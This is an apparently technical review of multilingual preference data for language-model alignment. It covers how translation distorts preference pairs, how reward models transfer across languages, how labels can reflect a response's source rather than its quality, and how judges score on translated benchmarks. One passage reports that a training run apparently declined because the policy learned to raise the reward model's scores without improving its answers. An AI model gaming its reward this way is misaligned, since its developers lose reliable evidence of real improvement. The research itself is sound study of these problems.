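Suppose a prompt asks for a one-line email telling a professor, David Lee, that Tuesday's seminar has moved to room 12. One response reads "Hi David, Tuesday's seminar is now in room 12." The other reads "Dear Professor Lee, Tuesday's seminar is now in room 21." An English labeller chooses the first because the second has the wrong room. Any competent Japanese translation keeps both numbers, so the label is still right.

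If the second email had the correct room number, the labeller might still choose the first because it sounds friendlier. That label would probably be wrong in Japanese, since calling a professor by first name is impolite. Alternatively, the translation system may replace "Hi David" with a standard polite greeting, making the two emails nearly identical, so the label would no longer mark a real difference.

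Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, measured this flattening of tone. They trained models on native speakers' ratings to score the politeness of Wikipedia editors' messages from 0 to 1. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 among messages written in Japanese, compared with 0.09 among messages translated from English. The spread also shrank in Chinese (0.20 to 0.13) and Spanish (0.23 to 0.17). Some of this may come from the scoring models, which were trained on native text and may score unfamiliar translated text near the middle of the scale. Two common automatic measures of translation quality did not detect the problem, so a developer who filters on them would keep the flattened pairs. Asking the translating model to preserve style helped. For translations into Japanese, the correlation between the politeness of the original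 and of the translation rose from 0.39 to 0.55.

Translation can destroy wordplay. In one pair from RewardBench, a standard English test for reward models, the prompt asks for two rhymes for "Moon". The chosen response is "Soon, Loon" and the rejected one is "Clone, June, Nore, Tune". In Spanish the word becomes *luna*, the chosen response *pronto, colimbo*, and the rejected one *clon, junio, Nore, melodía*. None of these rhymes with *luna*. The label is still defensible because the chosen response gives two words, as the prompt asked, but training on it makes a wrong answer more likely. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) removed such pairs from *M-RewardBench*, their translated version of the test, and corrected annotators' mistakes. Together, these changes raised native speakers' agreement with the English labels from 80–87% to 94–98%.

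Translation can similarly erase the difference between a working program and a buggy one. If the translation system turns `print` into Hindi in both, neither program works.

Translation can also add differences between the two responses in a pair. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) notes that when a system translates two English sentences separately, it may translate their shared words in different ways. Two responses that differ by one comma in English may then differ in several word choices in Chinese, and the DPO loss treats all those differences alike.

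Even when the important difference survives, a model may barely register it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, took 100 English pairs of a safe and an unsafe response and put them through Google Translate. They then measured how strongly three models favoured the safe one:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the safe response, $y_l$ is the unsafe one, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

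| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2.32 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The Chinese results suggest that the translations don't explain all of this. Llama and Qwen received the same Chinese text, and Qwen, which is strong in Chinese, separated the responses almost as well as in English. The translated responses therefore still differed in a way that a capable model could detect. In Bengali and Swahili no model had a large gap, so the experiment can't show whether the translations or the models were at fault. Models also tend to split Bengali words into more tokens, which can shrink a per-token average.

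### Leaving the training pairs in English

If translation damages pairs, a developer could train a reward model on the English originals and hope it also scores other languages well. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested this on models that are now old. They pooled pairs from five English datasets and kept 86,000 for training. Another reward model had labelled more than half of the pool. They then used X-ALMA, a translation model, to translate the pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese.

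The team trained a separate reward model on each version and tested each one on translations of RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher. "English" means training on the original pairs, and "translated" means training on their translations into the test language.

| Test language | Llama-3.2 3B: English | Translated | Qwen2.5 3B: English | Translated | Qwen2.5 7B: English | Translated |
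|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.3 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| Italian | 79.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| Korean | 71.6 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| Chinese | 70.2 | 65.6 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 70.7 | 69.6 |

At 3 billion parameters, English training did better in every comparison, and Hong and colleagues called English a lingua franca for reward models. Their 7-billion-parameter results are much less clear. English training did better by about a point or less in three languages and did worse in Spanish. The model trained on Spanish translations averaged 77.0% across the four test languages, compared with 76.0% for the English-trained model.

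The averages also don't show the large differences between types of pair. On Chinese chat pairs, the Llama model trained on Chinese translations scored 68.7% and the English-trained one 54.7%. On Chinese reasoning pairs (code and maths), the model trained on Chinese translations scored 52.6% and the English-trained one 79.3%.

Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to the base model's internal representations, which change least when the model is trained on English. They fed each reward model the same passages in five languages and compared its final hidden states. Training on Korean increased the similarity between the five languages' hidden states the most, and training on English increased it the least.

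Damaged code is a simpler explanation for the reasoning pairs. The English-trained Llama model's accuracy on safety pairs was 90.2% in English and 89.3% in Spanish. On reasoning pairs it fell from 95.5% to 72.4%, although a Python program should be the same in both languages. Reasoning had the smallest drop of any category in M-RewardBench, from which Gureja and colleagues had removed coding tasks that translate badly. X-ALMA therefore probably broke some of the code in both the training pairs and the test, and better translations might have given better results.

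Hong and colleagues also tested how the choice of reward model affects the policy trained with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and Qwen was then trained on those pairs with DPO. English-trained reward models raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 11.8 points, and at worst the result was 1.5 points lower than with a reward model trained on translations.

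Later tests give less reason to rely on English alone, especially for low-resource languages. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a safe and an unsafe response to a request for help with hotwiring cars. The model scored the safe response higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo, a language of northeastern India, it scored the unsafe one higher (−2.45 versus −3.64). The Bodo text was a translation, so poor translation may partly explain the result.

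In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained on English Reddit preferences matched only 57–62% of the labels on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, where guessing gives 50%. Adapting the models to the new language raised this to 62–68%. *mR3* (2025), which covers reward models for 72 languages, found that English was still the best language for their instructions and reasoning, but that training in the target language made them more reliable in that language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without preference pairs. It found that English was often not the best language to transfer from, and that Swahili and Telugu gained more from training data in those languages.

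### Translating only part of a response

Another way to protect code is to leave it untranslated. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-405B to translate English training data into Hindi. They instructed it to leave code, web addresses, file paths, mathematical symbols, technical abbreviations and markup tags unchanged, along with any example that would lose its point in Hindi. They also instructed it to keep the content of tables and bulleted lists, an instruction that would leave many chatbot answers largely in English if followed literally. They used Google Translate for the unsafe material, about 5% of the data, because language models often refuse to translate it.

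A second model then scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy, idiomaticity, terminology and format, and the team kept only those with full marks. Another filter checked whether the translated response still suited the translated prompt. About half of the 200,000 preference examples remained. Neither filter compared the two responses in a pair, so a pair could pass both even if translation had removed the reason one response was preferred.

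The team first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model on 200,000 English examples plus varying amounts of Hindi. With 20,000 to 100,000 filtered Hindi examples, selective translation led to better scores than Google's translation on all four Hindi tests. With 200,000 unfiltered Hindi examples, Google's translation led to better scores on three of the four.

Adding the English data helped most when there was little Hindi data. With 20,000 Hindi examples, it raised the share of maths problems the model solved from 29.5% to 38.7%. With 100,000, the share rose only from 39.0% to 40.9%. The mixed sets were also much larger, so the gain may come as much from their size as from the English.

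The advantage of selective translation mostly disappeared after DPO on English and Hindi pairs:

| Hindi test | Selective, filtered | Google, filtered | Selective, unfiltered | Google, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions (of 5) | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.39 | 4.24 |
| Maths (%) | 43.44 | 43.44 | 44.28 | 43.59 |
| Following instructions (%) | 55.51 | 55.67 | 57.10 | 58.84 |
| Conversation (of 10) | 4.97 | 4.62 | 4.51 | 5.01 |
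| Fluency (of 5) | 4.50 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 4.42 |

The conversation test should be the most sensitive to damaged code, since it concentrates on coding, maths and reasoning. But it has only 40 prompts, and which method wins depends on the filtering. Selective translation has a small, consistent lead in fluency, though the same model judged the outputs and filtered the data. Filtering halved the data with little loss in performance. The team did not try DPO without the Hindi pairs, so the results don't show how much those pairs added to the English ones.

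### Generating Chinese pairs instead

Jin and colleagues avoided translation by generating Chinese prompts from a catalogue of university subjects. GPT-4 scored both responses in each pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, but not for whether the Chinese sounded natural. It then scored them again with their order swapped, and the response with the higher average became the chosen one.

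Three native speakers, all PhD students, labelled 300 pairs as a check. They agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time and with GPT-4 79% to 89% of the time. This is close to the agreement that Gureja and colleagues found for translated labels before their clean-up, though the pairs were different.

Jin and colleagues then trained five models, each from two starting points, on their own pairs and on two existing Chinese sets. Their pairs gave the best DPO result on AlignBench, a Chinese test of general ability, in all ten cases when GPT-4o was the judge and in eight when DeepSeek-V3 was. GPT-4o scored Qwen2.5-7B at 6.62 with the new pairs, 6.46 with Chinese-DPO-Pairs and 6.29 with the human-labelled Huozi-RLHF.

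These results show that generated pairs can work well, but not that they work better than translated ones. The new set had about 15 times as many pairs as Huozi-RLHF and 24 times as many as Chinese-DPO-Pairs. Its responses were also more than twice as long as those in either set, and judge models often rate longer responses higher. A fair test would need a translated English set of similar size and quality.

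### Translate or generate?

The closest thing to a direct comparison of translated and directly written data comes from training judge models. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter judge on translated data in three languages and another on data that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote directly in the target languages. On MM-Eval, a test written mostly by native speakers, the judge trained on directly written data scored 64.8% and the judge trained on translated data scored 62.8%. On M-RewardBench, which is translated, the judge trained on translated data did better, scoring 78.2% against 76.9%. The differences are small, but a developer who tests only on translated benchmarks could easily underrate data written directly in the target language.

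Translation can turn one English set into hundreds of thousands of preference pairs in many languages. Because the pairs are parallel, a developer can check whether a model refuses the same dangerous request in each language. Some of the English labels also come from people, whereas pairs generated in a new language are often labelled only by a model. These advantages matter most for facts, maths and safety, where a good translation usually preserves the reason for the label.

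Generating pairs in the target language makes more sense than translating them for tone, humour and local questions. But it requires a model that writes the language well, and a language like Bodo may have neither such a model nor a good translation system.

Researchers can also translate only the prompts. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), the policy answered translated prompts in the target language, and the researchers scored each answer against the original English instruction. This worked better than translating the answers into English before scoring them.

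Some faults rarely occur in English data. The Dicta-LM team noticed that when a web search returned text in another language, their model would answer in that language. To correct this, they sampled responses with an added instruction to answer in Hebrew or English, as appropriate, then removed the instruction from the preference pairs.

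## Can the preference label mark where a response came from instead of how good it is?

A preference label can mark a response's source instead of its quality, and in one well-known multilingual dataset it mostly did. Dang and colleagues paired machine-translated responses with responses written directly in the target language, and the translated response lost in 91% of pairs. Other researchers deliberately use such gaps between sources or languages as an easy substitute for judging quality.

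### Translated answers against direct ones

The dataset began with about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT. The open translation model NLLB translated them into 22 other languages. Two Cohere models then answered the prompts. Command worked best in English, so it answered in English and its answers were machine-translated into the other 22 languages. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered each prompt in the prompt's own language. Cohere's reward model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen response.

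This design made sense because training would steer the policy away from translationese if most translated answers were rejected. Dang and colleagues suspected that translationese had limited Okapi's performance. Using two generators also gave more varied pairs than translating the same English pair 22 times.

A rule that rejects any response it detects as translated would reproduce 91% of the labels without analyzing the prompt or checking any facts.

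The two answers differed in more than translation. They came from different models, one of them better at languages other than English, and Command wrote its answers in English, so they may have kept English conventions after translation. The 91% could therefore come from translation errors, from Command being the weaker model, or from the reward model's own bias against translated text.

The team's check on the reward model doesn't settle this. On answers from Command and Command R+, the reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time. But two judges that each favoured Command R+ in 91% of pairs would agree about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²) even if their exceptions were unrelated.

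### How an offset changes the winner

Suppose the score that decides the label is the response's quality plus an offset for its source:

$$s(y) = q(y) + b\,t(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the quality a careful native reader would see, including fluency, and $t(y)$ is 1 for a translated response and 0 for a direct one. The offset $b$ is the labeller's adjustment for the source alone, which is negative if the labeller penalizes translated text and positive if it favours translated text.

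Say the tenant in Leipzig asks how to reduce her rent while the heating is out. The translated answer tells her to report the fault to her landlord first, because otherwise she can lose the right to a reduction. The direct answer is similar but omits this advice. A native reader would give the translated answer 6 and the direct one 5. An offset of −2 lowers the translated answer's score to 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this reduces its chance of winning from 73% on quality alone to 27%.

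An offset of −2 makes the label wrong only when the translated answer is better by less than two points.

The labels alone aren't enough to determine the size of the offset. The direct answer's chance of winning depends on $q_{\text{direct}} - q_{\text{translated}} - b$. If this quantity were the same in every pair, a 91% win rate would put it at about 2.3 points. A quality gap of 2.3 with no offset would produce that result, and so would a gap of 0.3 with an offset of −2. Every non-English pair compares a translated Command answer with a direct Command R+ answer, so distinguishing these cases would require other pairings, such as Command R+'s English answers translated into German against its direct German answers.

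### What DPO rewards in such pairs

The shortcut exists even if the offset is zero and every label is correct, because DPO can lower its loss by using any feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 German preference pairs, the rejected response shows marks of translation in 910 pairs and the chosen response shows them in the other 90. In 200 of the pairs, only one response contains a necessary fact, and that response is chosen 120 times and rejected 80 times. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so the net push is 910 − 90 = 820 against marks of translation and 120 − 80 = 40 towards the necessary fact. If the two features are equally easy to learn, the policy initially learns to avoid marks of translation about twenty times as fast as it learns to include the fact.

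The policy can also lower the loss substantially using that feature alone. If it raised the probability of the direct answer relative to the translated one by the same margin in every pair, regardless of what the answers contained, the average loss could fall from 0.693 to about 0.303. With the setting Dang and colleagues used (β = 0.5) and 300-token answers, this takes a change of less than 1% in each token's probability, so slightly different word choices throughout would be enough.

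This partly serves the team's stated aim, which was for the policy to learn to avoid translationese. But the policy can learn much less about anything else from these labels. In the flipped pair, DPO makes the complete answer about rent less likely and the incomplete one more likely.

The effect on the finished model also depends on how often the policy itself writes like a translation system. If it rarely does, learning to avoid such text will change its answers very little.

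### What training on this data achieved

The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which had outperformed Okapi's model, on four mixtures. Three had 50,000 prompts each, covering English alone, five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) or all 23 languages. The fourth had 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages.

They used each mixture in two ways. DPO learned from the Command and Command R+ pairs. The online method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), used only the prompts, had the policy write new answers during training, and scored them with the same reward model. For $k$ answers to one prompt, the update is

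$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. The team used two answers. If they score 7 and 5, the update makes the first more likely with a weight of +2 and the second less likely with a weight of −2. Both come from the policy, so a fixed offset for the source would cancel.

The table gives win and loss rates against the original Aya 23, averaged over all 23 languages. The rest are ties.

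| Training mixture | DPO: win | DPO: loss | RLOO: win | RLOO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 38.9 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 | 39.1 | 54.4 | 35.8 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 |

Preference pairs can still be useful when their labels confound quality with translation. The English-only mixture is the only one without translated answers, because Command wrote its English answers directly. Adding pairs in the other 22 languages, most of which have the translated answer as the rejected one, increased DPO's lead over the original model from 2.7 points to 9.9 without adding any prompts.

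RLOO did better than DPO on every mixture. The gap was clearest with five languages, where RLOO won 54.4% of comparisons and DPO won 43.8%. The other mixtures only weakly support the explanation that DPO's source-based labels caused this gap. With English alone, where translation played no part, RLOO's lead was 4.8 points larger than DPO's. That difference grew to 13.9 points with five languages, then fell to 6.1 and 5.2 with 23. It should have stayed large if the translated answers were the main reason DPO did worse.

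Training in a few languages also helped in others. After English-only training, DPO led the original model by an average of 2.0 points in the 22 languages it hadn't trained on, and RLOO led by 7.3. After training in five languages, the average leads in the other 18 were 3.8 and 19.4 points. Not every language improved, though. In Spanish, the DPO model trained on the largest mixture lost to the original by 10.5 points, although Spanish was in its training data. The RLOO model trained on that mixture beat the original in all 23 languages, by margins from 7 points (French) to 36 (Hindi).

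That largest RLOO run declined substantially after half a pass through the data, while every other run was at its best at the end of its two passes. The table shows the RLOO run's results from before the decline. The team suspects that the policy had found ways to raise the reward model's scores without improving its answers. With more prompts in all 23 languages, the reward model could be unreliable in more places. Online sampling removes the difference in source within a pair, but the policy can still exploit the reward model's other faults.

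The team didn't measure whether the policy's writing became less like a translation. The 200 test prompts were translated from English, and human translators had corrected them in only five languages. The set also left out instructions with cultural or geographic references, so it would not include a question about *Mietminderung*. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to judge whether answers were in the right language, relevant, comprehensible, grammatical and fluent, and a stiff, literal translation can meet all of these criteria.

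### Using the English answer as a yardstick

Preference pairs can make use of a gap between languages without including a translated answer. *MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this for maths. Its models solved more problems in English than in most other languages, so it used the model's English solution as the standard. The model wrote several solutions to a problem in, say, Chinese. A translation model then calculated the probability of the English solution as a translation of each Chinese one, and the Chinese solution with the higher score became the chosen response.

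In one problem, 182 students want mashed potatoes on the menu and 166 more than that want bacon. The model's English solution added the numbers and got 348. Its Chinese solution subtracted them and got 16, so it was a poor match for the English solution. After training, the model also added the numbers in Chinese.

The method needed only 1,700 problems and no answer key. It raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's average accuracy over ten languages from 41.2% to 57.4% on MSVAMP, a set of word problems unlike those in training. Accuracy in Bengali rose from 27.7% to 48.8%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions raised the average to 48.7%. On MGSM, a test closer to the model's original training data, accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 41.6%.

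Many of the English solutions must have been wrong, since the model initially solved about 47% of English problems like those used in training. The labels probably remained useful because correct solutions to a problem resemble one another, while wrong ones contain different errors. A correct English solution therefore matches a correct Chinese one, but a wrong English solution may not match any of the Chinese ones especially well.

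The candidate responses also have to differ from each other. When She and colleagues repeated the training with problems from the model's earlier training, its solutions were nearly identical, and accuracy on MSVAMP fell to 31.6%.

This label would be a poor measure of how good a letter or poem is. The score is higher when the English wording is easy to predict from the text, so a German letter that copies English sentence by sentence could outscore one that follows German conventions. This matters less in maths, where the chain of steps is more important than the wording.

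*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding* keeps the idea of an English yardstick but drops the English answer. It started from a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO on English preferences. The researchers used the log-ratio from the DPO loss to make this model its own reward model:

$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha|y|$$

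Here $y$ might be a German response, and $x_{\text{en}}$ is the original English prompt with an added instruction to answer only in German. The last term penalises length. The policy wrote ten German responses to each German prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the preference pair. Both are in German and come from the same model, so the label can't mark where a response came from.

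In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, GPT-4o checked 100 pairs per language. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which its judgment matched the label.

| How the response gets its score | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the English prompt | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| With the prompt in the response's language | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
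| With the English prompt, after translation into English | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| By a separate reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

Translating the responses before scoring them made the labels no better than chance. Even the best method disagreed with GPT-4o on about a third of the pairs. Okapi's labels also came from translated responses, but ChatGPT ranked them.

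Two rounds of training nearly doubled the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, from 13.7% to 26.4%. Some of that gain came from longer answers. After correcting for length, the win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. The method removes the difference in source, but the score still depends on English preferences.

### Choosing the translated answer

In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the opposite labelling to the Command dataset. They had Llama 3 8B answer a prompt in English and, separately, in Russian, then translate its English answer into Russian. They always labelled the translation as chosen and the direct Russian answer as rejected. For the English prompt, they labelled the direct English answer as chosen over one translated from another language. They trained on these pairs without having a judge review them first.

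The justification for labeling responses by origin is that the model's English answers were much better and translation preserved most of the advantage. GPT-4 gave 100 answers of each type a score out of 10, and separately picked the better answer in 100 pairs per language.

| Language | Direct answer | Translated English answer | GPT-4 agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 57% |
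| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 57% |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 60% |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 74% |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 79% |

The Russian and Japanese scores are very low because the model often answered in the wrong language. In Spanish, where the model was competent, GPT-4 disagreed with 43% of the labels.

Training on 1,000 prompts per language, in two rounds, raised the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 14.7% to 22.2%. The first round produced most of the gain. Russian rose from 7.8% to 18.0% after the first round and 19.3% after the second, while German rose from 8.7% to 16.9% and then fell to 16.0%.

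The preference labels may not have caused most of this gain. Yang and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the translated English answers, with no rejected responses. This raised the average win rate across Spanish, Russian, German and French from 12.2% to 17.4%, about three quarters of the gain from the full method, which reached 19.2%. The rejected responses mattered more for English, where the full method raised the win rate from 24.9% to 34.1% and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%.

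The policy also learns what good Russian looks like from translated text. Yang and colleagues argue that a language model's translations are more natural than those of older systems. They also argue that these translations differ from the machine-translated test prompts, so the policy can't gain an unfair advantage from shared translationese. But they concede that the translations may still contain artefacts. Most of their tests were translated too, and they didn't ask native speakers whether the answers sounded natural.

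Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding compares its own method with one that labels every translated answer as better. Starting from the same English-aligned Llama 3 model, its method reached an average win rate of 26.4%, against 17.0% for the translation label. The paper attributes the lower rate to the label being too coarse and to that method not correcting for length.

In maths, a developer can check the assumption directly with an answer key. Yang and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved correctly in English, then labelled the translated solution as preferred, as before. Average accuracy on MGSM over five languages rose from 51.5% to 63.2%, slightly above the 61.3% they obtained on the same amount of data with MAPO, which does not use an answer key.

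### Rejecting the English answer

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, went further and removed quality from the label. Their method, CLO, translates an English prompt and its answer, for example into Swahili. It labels the Swahili answer as chosen and the English answer as rejected for the Swahili prompt, and reverses the labels for the English prompt. Both answers contain the same information, so the label marks only which language suits the prompt. If the Swahili is a clumsy translation of good English, the label may favour the worse text, but a user who asked in Swahili would probably still prefer the Swahili answer.

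Because the preference is reversed for English prompts, the policy has to match the language of the prompt and can't lower its loss by always avoiding English. Training combines these pairs with ordinary fine-tuning on the translated answers.

Lee and colleagues applied CLO to 6,400 highly rated OpenAssistant examples and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. GPT-4o judged the answers, with instructions to consider whether they were in the right language. For Llama 3 8B, CLO won 83.0% of comparisons in Swahili, 77.8% in Korean and 70.4% in Chinese, but only 54.6% in German. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by standard DPO on the same cross-lingual data won 65.4% in Swahili.

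Much of the Swahili gain may simply be a gain in answering in Swahili. The same model's score on a Swahili reading test hardly changed, from 42.0% to 42.6%, although its score on exam questions that required written-out answers rose from 27.6% to 33.4%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, tested CLO on pairs whose responses also differed in quality. They translated 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs with GPT-5 and compared CLO with DPO on the original quality labels, for three models and five languages. CLO had the lower win rate in 13 of the 15 cases. With Llama 3 in Korean, for example, CLO won 53.4% of comparisons against an ordinarily fine-tuned model, and DPO won 66.0%. On unseen pairs, CLO barely changed the models' preference for the better answer, as expected when the label contains no information about quality. CLO beat DPO only in Swahili, with Llama 2 and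 Mistral, and both times it still lost to the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

The researchers' own method, CRPO, ranks four answers to each prompt. For a Korean prompt, the order is good Korean, good English, bad Korean, bad English. The policy therefore learns to prefer Korean to English when the answers are equally good, but to prefer a good English answer to a bad Korean one. With Llama 3, CRPO won 68.8% of comparisons in Korean and 62.2% in Swahili, where DPO won 47.0%. When they gave all the comparisons in the ranking equal weight, performance dropped and the bias towards English returned.

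### When is the gap a fair substitute for quality?

These methods disagree about which text to reward. The table shows what each does with a prompt in a language other than English.

| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Usually Command R+'s direct answer | Usually Command's translated answer |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's English answer, translated | The model's direct answer |
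| CLO | The translated answer | The same answer in English |
| MAPO | The sample closer to the English solution | The sample further from it |
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | The sample with the higher score under the English prompt | The sample with the lower score |

Translated text is on the rejected side in the first row and on the chosen side in the next two. Guo and colleagues' Chinese experiment also put back-translated text on the rejected side. The side differs because the translations were paired with different alternatives. Command's translated answers were paired with answers from a model that was good at the language, while Llama 3's were paired with its own direct answers, which for Japanese were often in another language.

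The source of a response can therefore stand in for its quality when the gap between sources is large and concerns what the developer wants to teach. Answering in the right language meets both conditions, as does solving a maths problem when the English solution is known to be correct. Spanish answers from Llama 3 don't meet the first condition, since a one-point gap in average score left 43% of the labels in doubt. Tone and naturalness usually fail the second. An English answer may be more complete than one written directly in German but become less natural when machine-translated, and a single label can't reward the completeness without also rewarding the unnatural phrasing.

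Labels based on where a response came from can also become less accurate as training proceeds. After one round of Yang and colleagues' method, the labels' accuracy in Japanese dropped sharply, although Japanese wasn't in the training data. The model had mostly stopped answering in the wrong language, so its direct answers were no longer so clearly worse than the responses they were compared with. The best generators of 2026 rarely answer in the wrong language, so such methods have little to correct in widely spoken languages.

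The gap is still wide in low-resource languages, but the chosen response may be poor too. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on its own translations into Swahili, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 1.0% to 2.1%, compared with 3.5% when they used Google Translate instead. In Thai, the win rate rose from 2.8% to 28.1% with Llama 3's translations and to 29.1% with Google Translate's.

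## How accurate and consistent are the models that label preferences in other languages?

Labels assigned by a model are only as reliable as the model's judgment. Researchers therefore test labelling models, which include judges and reward models, for accuracy and consistency. Accuracy tests use preference pairs whose better response is already known and count how often the model picks it. Consistency tests present the same content in several languages and count how often the model's verdict changes.

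A model can be consistent across languages without being accurate, or the reverse. A model that always picks the first response is perfectly consistent but no more accurate than random guessing. A model that labels 80% of pairs correctly in English and 80% in Turkish may get different pairs wrong in each language, so its preference could change with the language for up to 40% of pairs.

### Accuracy on translated pairs

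The most widely used accuracy test outside English is M-RewardBench (October 2024). Gureja and colleagues translated 2,869 RewardBench pairs into each of 23 languages with Google Translate, then had people check the translations. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) incorrectly describes these as professional human translations. Half the pairs test maths or code, and the rest test chat and safety.

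All the models tested did worse on the translated pairs than on the English ones, by up to 13%. Prompted judges lost 3% on average and 6% at most. Reward models lost more than 8% on average, as did models trained with DPO and used as their own reward models. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points on maths and code but by about 6 on chat and safety. One reward model, URM-Llama-3.1-8B, lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat, while none of the prompted judges in the top ten lost more than 3.

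Accuracy varied much more across languages for some models than for others. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% (Persian) and 85.2% (French), while the reward model Tülu 2.5 13B scored between 56.3% (Hindi) and 75.2% (Portuguese).

Models tended to do better in languages with more digital text, in Latin and Cyrillic scripts, and in the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families. These effects are hard to separate with so few languages. For example, models scored low in Turkish, the only Turkic language in the test, although it uses Latin script and has plenty of digital text. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of the tested languages counts as low-resource, so the test can't show how models do in low-resource languages.

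Translation quality explains some of the drop in scores from English. When Gureja and colleagues replaced translations by the open model NLLB with better ones from Google, scores rose by 1 to 3 points. That is close to the average loss for judges, so a judge that scored lower in Turkish may have been fairly good at Turkish but been given poor translations. The team didn't test human translations, which would have helped settle this.

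In a smaller part of the benchmark, models choose between two translations that people have rated. When one English-to-German translation was clearly better, GPT-4o picked it 95% of the time. When the ratings were close, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time, and the best model in the study reached 69%. Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, but this task is much more like choosing between two readable Swedish responses from GPT-5 than a maths problem is.

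### Newer scores, and two figures for GPT-4o

Scores on M-RewardBench have risen since 2024. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested the judges and the reward model used in its experiments. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range, including its own DIBJudge, which was trained not to favour machine-translated text over human writing.

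| Model | M-RewardBench (%) | English RewardBench (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 91.0 | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.8 | – | Zhang, Basirat and Elliott |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 88.8 | 89.7 | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | – | Zhang, Basirat and Elliott |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1 | 88.8 | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
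| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 | 88.8 | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 86.0 | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | – | Gureja and colleagues |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | 78.9 | – | Zhang, Basirat and Elliott |

Several of these models now score almost as well in other languages as in English. Skywork's result is striking because its preference training was entirely in English, although its base model, Qwen3, is multilingual. It scored 90% to 91% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, and averaged about 87% in the other 17 languages.

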